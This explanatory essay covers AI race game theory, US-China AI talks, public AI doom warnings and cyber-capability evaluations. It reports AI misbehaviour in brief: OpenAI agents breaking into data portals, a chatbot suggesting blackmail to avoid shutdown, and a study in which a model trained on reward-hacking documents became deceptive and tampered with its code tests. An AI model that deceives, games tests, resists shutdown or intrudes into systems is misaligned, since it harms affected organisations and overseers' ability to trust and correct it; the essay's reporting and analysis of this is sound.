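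Belief in the danger has the opposite effect. Suppose both states also think that any AI built in a race has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, an outcome they value at zero. The lone racer's prize falls from 5 to 2.5, and the value of racing together falls from 1 to 0.5. A state should then race only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to race, as in the original game. An official who accepts the warnings' claims about AI's power but ignores those about its danger still faces the version of the game in which racing is always best.

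All these results depend on the invented numbers. They also assume that each state acts as a single decision-maker and chooses only once, without any way to check on the other or make a binding agreement. If the states expect to play again and can see what the other did, pacing can still be worthwhile even with a prize of 5. For instance, if each would respond to the other's racing by racing in every later round, a better than even chance of another round each time is enough. But a decisive weapon would leave no later round in which to punish the winner.

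### Giving up safety to win

Real competitors can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

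How much safety a team gives up depends partly on its "enmity", or how much it dislikes seeing another team succeed. A team with zero enmity does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", which implies an enmity of at least 1.

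The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when ability varies between 0 and 1, so that a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by being the ablest instead of the least able:

| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
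| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. More competitors usually make it more dangerous, though not always when teams know only their own ability. Surprisingly, information also adds to the danger. When everyone's ability is public, the leader decides how careful to be based on its lead over the next team. At full enmity, a leader who is ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2 and has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while a leader who is ahead by 1 can be completely safe.

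Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful, so their model cannot be evidence that a superweapon is possible. They also assume that every precaution slows a team down and that no team can drop out or make a deal. They suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams as ways out of the race, but admit that secrecy about abilities can make trust harder to build.

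This result about information is consistent with the two-state game, in which a state would like to know that its rival is pacing. The game is about what the rival intends, whereas the model is about what the rival can do. An American official would be calmed by proof that China was deliberately going slowly, but alarmed by proof that it was only a month behind.

The way people talk about a rival can influence both hostility toward it and predictions of what it will do. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of talking about a race as well as the risks of an actual race, such as companies cutting corners on safety. The talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But the paper's argument is about possible risks, and nobody has measured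 how much a speech about the AI race changes what an official expects of China.

### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is a better-documented case of a false belief about a rival. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies could not check this. In 1958 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his presidential campaign.

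American satellites then began to photograph the places where the missiles were expected to be. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for them at between 10 and 25, though historians usually put the true number at four.

By then Kennedy, who had become president in January, had ordered more missile submarines and faster production of the Minuteman missile. In 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union was also building quickly, and by about 1970 it had more missiles on land than the United States. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense for most of this period, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans in 1961.

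McNamara's admission supports the idea of a self-fulfilling race, although the large Soviet lead that Americans had feared never appeared. The United States ended up far ahead instead, and the belief that came true was the broader one that both countries were building missiles as fast as they could. The United States also kept building after it knew the gap was imaginary, partly because the air force and Congress wanted more missiles, and partly because planners had to guess what the Soviet Union might build next. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to catch up, especially after they had to withdraw their missiles from Cuba in 1962. The false estimate probably made the arms race start sooner or grow larger, though it is hard to say by how much.

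Satellites could settle the question of the missile gap in 1961 because a missile needs a launch site, which can be photographed. Satellites can also photograph an AI data centre, but the pictures can't show whether its computers are running a hospital's software or training a system meant to surpass people.

### Is China racing?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, thinks Americans are making a similar mistake about China. His Wire China article, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, contrasts the long-term development goals of China's AI strategy with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He has called the idea of a race for a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction".

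China's published plans mostly support him. Its cabinet issued the AI+ Initiative in August 2025 to promote the use of AI throughout the economy and public services. The initiative set targets for the use of AI devices and agents in important sectors to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, also emphasised using AI. Neither document set a date for AGI. The American AI Action Plan also promoted the use of AI, but presented it as part of a race for dominance.

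The Party's proposals also called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. A government that cared only about using AI might want this, because American export controls could cut off its supply, but a government secretly racing for AGI might want it too.

Spending is just as hard to interpret. In February 2025 Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, promised about $53 billion over three years for computing and AI. A month earlier, Microsoft had said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year. These figures cover only two companies in early 2025, but they are consistent with a more modest Chinese effort. However, a company that cannot buy enough advanced chips will spend less on them, no matter how ambitious it is.

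Leaders of Chinese AI laboratories have stated more ambitious goals than those in the state's plans. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and named superintelligence as the eventual aim. These statements may be partly meant to attract staff and investors, as similar statements are in California, but they make it hard to claim that only American companies are trying to build AGI or superintelligence.

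According to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, Chinese companies have also worked around the chip shortage by renting computing power in South-East Asian data centres, where they trained increasingly capable models on Nvidia chips they could not buy directly. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, accepts that the United States is ahead but says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The Chinese military hopes AI will help it make decisions faster than its enemies, the analyst Kitsch Liao told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

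This is good evidence that the two countries are competing over chips, customers and military uses of AI, but weak evidence that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence first in order to dominate the world. The word "race" is used for both kinds of contest, and a Lowy Institute article objects that calling AI development a race suggests a finish line, with a winner and a loser. A country that falls behind in selling AI this year can recover later, but it could not recover if a rival built a decisive weapon.

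China's public plans look more like those of a government that values the lone racer's prize in the two-state game at 2 than at 5. American talk of dominance could change that by convincing Chinese officials that the prize is larger than they thought or that the United States will certainly race. But public plans are a poor guide to secret ones, as they were during the Manhattan Project.

American policy may already have encouraged some of the behaviour it was meant to counter. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that there had been few Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China could buy under licence. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he attributed this to China's efforts to develop its own chips. Export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to develop them, and American officials can then point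 to those chips as evidence of a race. But China's effort began before the controls, with a large state fund for chipmakers set up in 2014, eight years before the Biden administration's restrictions.

The game also leaves out the companies, which began racing one another before governments took much interest. OpenAI's founders set out to beat Google, and the two companies would still compete even if the US and Chinese governments trusted each other completely.

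### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China began talking about AI as a shared danger. Bessent suggested an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The talks did not cover chip export controls. Four days later the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

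Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises. The White House named the new talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China kept calling them a dialogue on AI, and its foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

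The channel could help when one country's AI does something that looks like an attack. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government data portal, among other sites. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would assure the other that a similar intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not deliberate. A quick, believable explanation might keep a rival from taking an accident as a sign that a race, or even a war, had begun.

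To give that explanation, a government has to know what its own companies' systems are doing. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, said the November talks should settle the same questions, and suggested deadlines for reporting and consequences for a side that failed to report.

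When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they had still agreed only in principle to explore such a channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* adds that it remained unclear what the channel would cover and how it would work. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date for the next round of talks.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not take major military action on its own. According to VOA, no written statement contained this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, and that Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in 2024 that people must decide whether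 to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version is broader, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored. Human involvement might mean approving a whole operation in advance, or it might require a commander to confirm every strike.

Nothing in these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and China threatened countermeasures. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues also thought traditional arms control was poorly suited to AGI. One alternative they proposed was an "AI cartel" that would separate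 military from civilian uses.

Chan thought Trump was more willing to talk because he was confident that the United States was ahead. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* similarly predicts that a leader with a large enough lead has no reason to take risks. But it also predicts that this caution will disappear as the follower gets closer, and McGuire thinks China is already close.

### Warnings as training data

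Beliefs about AI can also affect AI through its training text, even if no official shares them. Language models learn from text that includes stories, essays and research papers about machines that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns from this text how an AI typically behaves might behave the same way.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI, including extra documents of both kinds that they wrote for the purpose. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made the models behave noticeably worse in tests of misalignment. Misalignment scores fell from 45 per cent to 9 per cent with more documents about well-behaved AI.

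Tice and colleagues found that the further training that companies normally give a model before release weakened the documents' effects but did not remove them.

Researchers at Anthropic had reported a related result in January 2025. They trained a model on invented documents claiming that Claude, the company's AI, tends to cheat by exploiting flaws in how people score its work. The documents did not show the model how to cheat, but it became more inclined to flatter and deceive, and occasionally tampered with the tests for its own code. Further standard training removed the worst of this behaviour.

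These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than anything in the history of missiles, because the researchers could change the text while keeping other things the same. But the models in the 2026 experiment were smaller than those that frontier laboratories sell, and a bad test score is not the same as real-world harm. The researchers also added far more text on one subject than any essayist could write. The results therefore don't show that existing warnings have made today's AI systems dangerous or contributed to the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026.

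The experiment's results make one kind of self-fulfilling doom claim plausible. A prediction that AI will deceive its makers could be false when someone writes it and become slightly more true when a model learns from it. A model would still need dangerous abilities to cause a catastrophe, and the results did not suggest that the documents gave the model those abilities.

Tice and colleagues recommend that developers think about alignment when they choose the text a model is first trained on. A laboratory could leave some of the warnings about AI out of that text, or add more about well-behaved AI. This would be a better remedy than keeping quiet about the danger, because people could still read the warnings, and engineers cannot fix a problem that nobody describes.

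## Why do some warnings about AI reach the public while others do not?

Jacob Coxon was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for about four months when he resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". By late September his thread had more than 170 million views, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Better-known people had been giving similar warnings for years, mostly to much smaller audiences.

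### Six warnings

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, compared Coxon's post with earlier warnings. Coxon provided another comparison on 13 November when he issued a second warning, which Infobae described in *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026).

| Date | Who | Message | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on leaving Google | AI could end in catastrophe, and might arrive much sooner than he had thought | Worldwide news, but no comparable count |
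| May 2024 | Jan Leike, who had co-led alignment research at OpenAI | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, who had worked on safeguards at Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in two days |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories | The government should support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI | No comparable count |
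| September 2026 | Coxon | AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade" | Over 170 million views |
| November 2026 | Coxon | AI training is improving ever faster, and the leading companies should pause next year | Just over 1 million views |

Fortune's journalists used generative AI in their research, though an editor checked the article. Other outlets support its figure of more than 100 million views for Coxon's post in the first few days. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported 115 million on 9 September, and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* cited Bloomberg for 150 million. The Next Web also gave the July letter roughly 1,400 signatures, perhaps because people kept signing it. The counts for Leike and Sharma have less support and are best treated as rough. X can also count the same person more than once, so a post may have fewer readers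 than views.

Leike's post was worded very differently from Coxon's, though Lichtenberg calls the two nearly identical. Leike complained about his employer's priorities, while Coxon told readers what might kill them and when.

The wording of a title can affect how many people a warning about AI reaches. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper. It then reached 10 million views. YouTube might have promoted the video later anyway, but he had changed only the title.

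### A public that was already angry

By September people had more reasons to fear or resent AI. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so a warning about uncontrollable machines no longer sounded purely hypothetical. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, mentioned AI models "breaking out of their labs" when she responded to Coxon. But the July letter had also followed an escape by OpenAI's models, and it caused much less alarm even though Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed it.

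Lichtenberg puts more weight on opposition to data centres. Hardly anyone outside the industry argued about them when Hinton left Google. Three organisations that track public opinion found that Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, at least 71 per cent of people in two polls opposed having a data centre nearby. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, had moved to pause or restrict construction.

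This anger explains the politicians' response better than it explains the number of views. In one poll, 77 per cent of respondents worried about higher electricity prices, and a senator who took Coxon seriously could expect their approval for standing up to AI companies. But someone angry about an electricity bill has no particular reason to share a post about extinction.

Coxon's November post is a useful check on both explanations. The break-ins were still recent, data centres were still unpopular and Coxon was now famous, yet the post got less than a hundredth of the views of his first. It was also harder to understand, as it was about a chart from Anthropic's presentation to investors that showed the company getting more out of the computing power it used for training. The chart's vertical axis had no numbers, and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought a footnote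 describing the points as illustrative left the chart without any content. Many readers had also already heard Coxon's main message, so the second warning surprised them less.

### Colleagues who agreed

Former employees may hold grudges, so it matters whether the people they worked with support them. Coxon said in his thread that executives and senior researchers often softened their language for the press but expressed fear in private, as quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger publicly backed him less than two hours later, according to L'ADN's *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?*. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, said that more senior employees were generally more worried.

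Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* judged that Hubinger's support made the warning "vastly more explosive". Axios explains that inside a laboratory, an estimate like Hubinger's of more than 10 per cent can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something that has never happened. Outsiders heard it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety give the next generation of aircraft a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

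Hubinger replied while the post was already spreading, so nobody can tell how many of its views came from his reply. The July letter had far more supporters, but it was a joint request for policy tools, while Hubinger gave a frightening number in his own name.

### Small differences and luck

Coxon's post could have spread a hundred times further than Sharma's without being a hundred times more convincing. Suppose a post starts with 100,000 views from its author's friends and followers. If every 1,000 views lead to reposts that bring in 900 more, the post will have 1 million views by the time people stop sharing it. If they bring in 999 instead, an increase of 11 per cent, it will have 100 million.

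When a post is this close to spreading on its own, a lucky posting time or a repost from one celebrity can greatly change how many people see it. X's software also selects what to show people, and outsiders can't see all the criteria it uses. As Lichtenberg points out, Coxon's larger audience does not make his claim more credible than Hinton's or Sharma's.

### Help from friends and professionals

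Some people thought the post had spread too well to be luck. Elon Musk said he did not believe a post from a new, almost inactive account had ever spread like this. David Sacks, by then chair of the president's council of science advisers, pointed out that The Wall Street Journal had published an article within hours, and that several campaigners for AI regulation were among the first to repost the thread. Daniel Kokotajlo had also appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast that day. Sacks said an acquaintance had seen the Journal's article 18 minutes before Coxon posted, but L'ADN notes that nobody can now check this.

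On 24 September the news site Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, had been working with Coxon. Pirate Wires had an email from the day after his post in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. The firm's clients included both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher. When a Fox News host asked Coxon on 9 September whether he had worked with any third parties, he replied "Not at all." According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), he later told The Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it, but that about ten people in a group chat had helped spread it.

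RedState is a partisan conservative site, but it is right that these answers are hard to reconcile with the report. If the report is accurate, Coxon's answer on Fox News was misleading. The email shows help with interviews after the post, but it does not show that anyone planned the post itself. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks Coxon's fear is sincere. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes him as someone who feared AI long before he joined the laboratories, and who had help from an experienced network in choosing when to speak out.

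Friends and publicists mostly enlarge a post's first audience. In the simple model of sharing, doubling the first audience only doubles the total audience, but making the message slightly more shareable can multiply the total many times. An organised network may have been necessary for Coxon's success, but it was not sufficient, because otherwise his November post should have done better too.

Campaigners also openly pay for audiences. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026. One video that it paid an established creator to make had 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that it sponsored had 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. In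 Berkeley, the eight-week Frame Fellowship supported creators who agreed to devote 60 per cent of their output to AI's effects on society.

These campaigns can reliably pay to reach one or two million people, about as many as saw Sharma's post, but winning agreement is harder. Hank Green, who presents SciShow, said he took the various views seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. The other side also spends money, through political funding groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and others.

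### What politicians did with the warning

Several politicians used Coxon's post to support something they already wanted. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed halting data centre construction and banning superintelligence, invited senators to a briefing on AI's dangers and promised a bill to pause development. Trahan promoted the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to oversee advanced models. Sacks called for Anthropic's share sale to be delayed until the whistleblower's claims had been investigated.

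Senator Ted Cruz's response was more surprising, because he was one of the loudest supporters of beating China in AI. He called the risk "scary as hell", and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that he thought AI needed guardrails. Calling for guardrails commits a senator to much less than supporting a pause, but Cruz had less to gain from the warning than Sanders did.

The Pentagon rejected the alarm raised by Anthropic's staff. Its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He thought the free market and cooperation between industry and government could reduce the harm. His department was in a court dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military uses of the company's models, and had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. That gave him a reason to dismiss the alarm, but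 he could still be right.

By late October the argument in Washington had moved on to the details of legislation. Someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress, a variation on the FRONTIER Act that would have overridden much state law. TheZvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, protesters gathered outside its headquarters. Coxon, who was there, told AFP that only political action would slow the companies down, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

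By then Coxon himself was also attracting attention. At a Stanford event on 9 November, he called the OpenAI shares he still owned "blood money". Asked why he kept them, he said he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations.

### What journalists choose to report

Journalists had given AI this kind of attention before. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, studied how the excitement about ChatGPT spread between November 2022 and August 2024. He examined the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles. He found four building blocks:

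- Strategic ignorance, in which companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge although they produce text from statistical patterns. OpenAI's page invited people to "Ask me anything".
- The weird and eerie, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a Times reporter to leave his wife.
- The battle, a spectacle of technology giants fighting for the lead.
- Crossing the line of the normal, with predictions of either apocalypse or an almost religious salvation.

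Bareis found that reporters at the Times sometimes used the language of battle more than the companies' chief executives did. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told the paper that talk of a "race" sometimes worried him.

Coxon's story included three of the four building blocks: machines escaping control, rival companies racing, and the possible end of humanity. Leike's departure was easier to report as an office dispute at OpenAI. But Bareis cannot show that such coverage changed readers' minds, because he chose the articles by hand from one newspaper and interpreted their language without measuring its effect. His definition of hype also assumes that the predictions are implausible.

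The science writer Philip Ball complained in Prospect that journalists hardly questioned the source of Coxon's and Hubinger's claims, and assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. Emily Bender told him that people in the industry are too readily believed whether they promote AI or fear it, while critics are ignored or put in a "sceptics box".

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. That makes him a good witness to how fast models are improving, but it gives him no special knowledge of whether a hostile AI could defeat armies or spread a disease. Reporters could reasonably have asked biologists and security specialists about that part of his warning. Ball says the real answer to such claims is about how they are framed, not how probable they are. But the probabilities still matter to anyone deciding what to do, and choosing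 better experts would not by itself make the dangers less likely.

### Does talk of doom distract from present harms?

Bareis, Ball and many other critics think that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms that AI already causes. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) noted that technology executives were warning of extinction just as people across the political spectrum were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. She argued that the warnings helped the executives avoid talking about known harms, whatever they believed about extinction.

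*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this claim between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 9,300 were in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated the risks.

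The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was not quite statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which was larger, the difference was close to zero and in the opposite direction. Every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

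This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of worry. But five headlines are much less than months of news coverage. A survey participant can also rate two dangers highly without giving anything up, whereas a Senate committee with time for one more hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, says that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, regulation and institutional agendas. Lennard's argument is mainly about these, so Hoes and Gilardi have not refuted it.

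The events of September 2026 only weakly support the claim. Sanders campaigned against data centres and superintelligence at the same time, so the two causes need not compete. If Lichtenberg is right, anger about present harms also helped the extinction warning reach an audience.

Many people may see a warning and do nothing about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not led to lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and see no obvious connection between the danger and their own lives. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to take AI safety seriously, so they had no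 obvious reason to play down the power of extinction warnings. But they ran the test before Coxon's post, and nobody has shown whether the post's huge audience acted differently afterwards.

### Fear and violence

In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race, and that he had a manifesto listing AI leaders to kill. Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, also mentions the Zizians, a small group that has been linked to six deaths, and whose leader had come to see AI as a threat to humanity.

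Abrams argues that people who expect an apocalypse tolerate more risk and may think ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She compares them with followers of Islamic State and with Ted Kaczynski, who sent bombs for nearly twenty years because he thought industrial society was heading for disaster. Her argument is plausible, since a person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone could see attacking them as self-defence.

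A few cases cannot show how much the belief adds to the risk of violence. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times, and almost none of them attack anyone. Because violence is so rare, researchers would have to compare very large numbers of people who fear AI with otherwise similar people who do not. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" for the attack on Altman. OpenAI is the target of much of that rhetoric, and Altman, its chief executive, has himself warned that AI could go badly wrong.

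Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but to rely on facts instead of fear. That is sound advice against exaggeration, but an accurate warning of a serious danger would also frighten people.

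## How can an outsider tell amplification from evidence?

Sociologists studying other fields have found it only partly true that the people who build a technology understand it best. Many reporters assumed this when Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger warned that AI might kill everyone.

### Are insiders the best judges?

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) examines how close knowledge of a technology affects people's confidence in it. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, wrote that a technology's makers have doubts because they know about the failed tests and the guesses in the calculations. People who are committed to the technology but only use it, such as an officer who plans around a missile's official accuracy, doubt it least. Doubt rises again among people far from the technology, especially if they distrust the organisation behind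 it or prefer a rival weapon. The trough in the title is the dip at the committed users on a graph of doubt against distance from the technology.

The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe is an insider who has doubts about climate models. "The more you know about models, the less you trust them," she said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*. She still relies on them because scientists keep running them on past periods and comparing the results with observations.

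But the people who build a technology can also be worse at judging it than its users. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with, and found that the modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see their models' shortcomings. She also thought MacKenzie's account was too simple, because modellers use models as well as build them, and people in several places contribute to each one.

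The same is true of AI. In a frontier laboratory, one team may choose the text a model learns from while another tests whether it can break into computers. Each team knows its own work well but, like a user, takes much of the rest on trust.

The trough is only a rough guide to who doubts AI and why. Researchers who train models see them fail every day. Executives, investors and officials rely mostly on what researchers tell them, and many have staked money or a career on AI's success, so they are the most likely to doubt it too little. Critics who distrust the companies are on the far side of the trough, where doubt is high again. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is also on that side. He knows the field well but has long argued for a rival approach that combines neural networks with the explicit rules of older AI.

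Doubt about whether a model will do as it is told can lead a researcher to conclude either that it is useless or that it is dangerous. A person's closeness to the technology doesn't show which conclusion is right, so it is more useful to ask what each witness has seen. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts Coxon as a witness to how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, because Coxon worked there for about three years. Marcus regards other parts of Coxon's warning as speculation or outside Coxon's expertise.

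### Five checks

An outsider who cannot examine an AI system can still ask five questions about a claim:

- Has someone independent measured it?
- How many separate origins do the reports have?
- What is the speaker's forecasting record?
- What did the claim cost the speaker?
- By what date could it fail?

The questions apply equally to a company's boast, a warning and a sceptic's dismissal. People made all three kinds of claim about Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic kept from the general public in April 2026.

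Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It reported that the company's model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

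Sceptics replied within days. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, dismissed the drama as "BS from self-delusion" in a post quoted by NewsX. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, felt that the company had "played" the public. He pointed out that the testers had switched off sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. He also thought Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models, and that free models could do a fair amount of the same work. Bruce Schneier, in *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, agreed that smaller models were just as capable. Schneier is a well-known security researcher, so an outsider could not simply side with the experts.

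### What independent testers found

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes exercises in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

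A harder test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from looking around to taking full control. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16. Neither finished a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves the systems that run industrial equipment.

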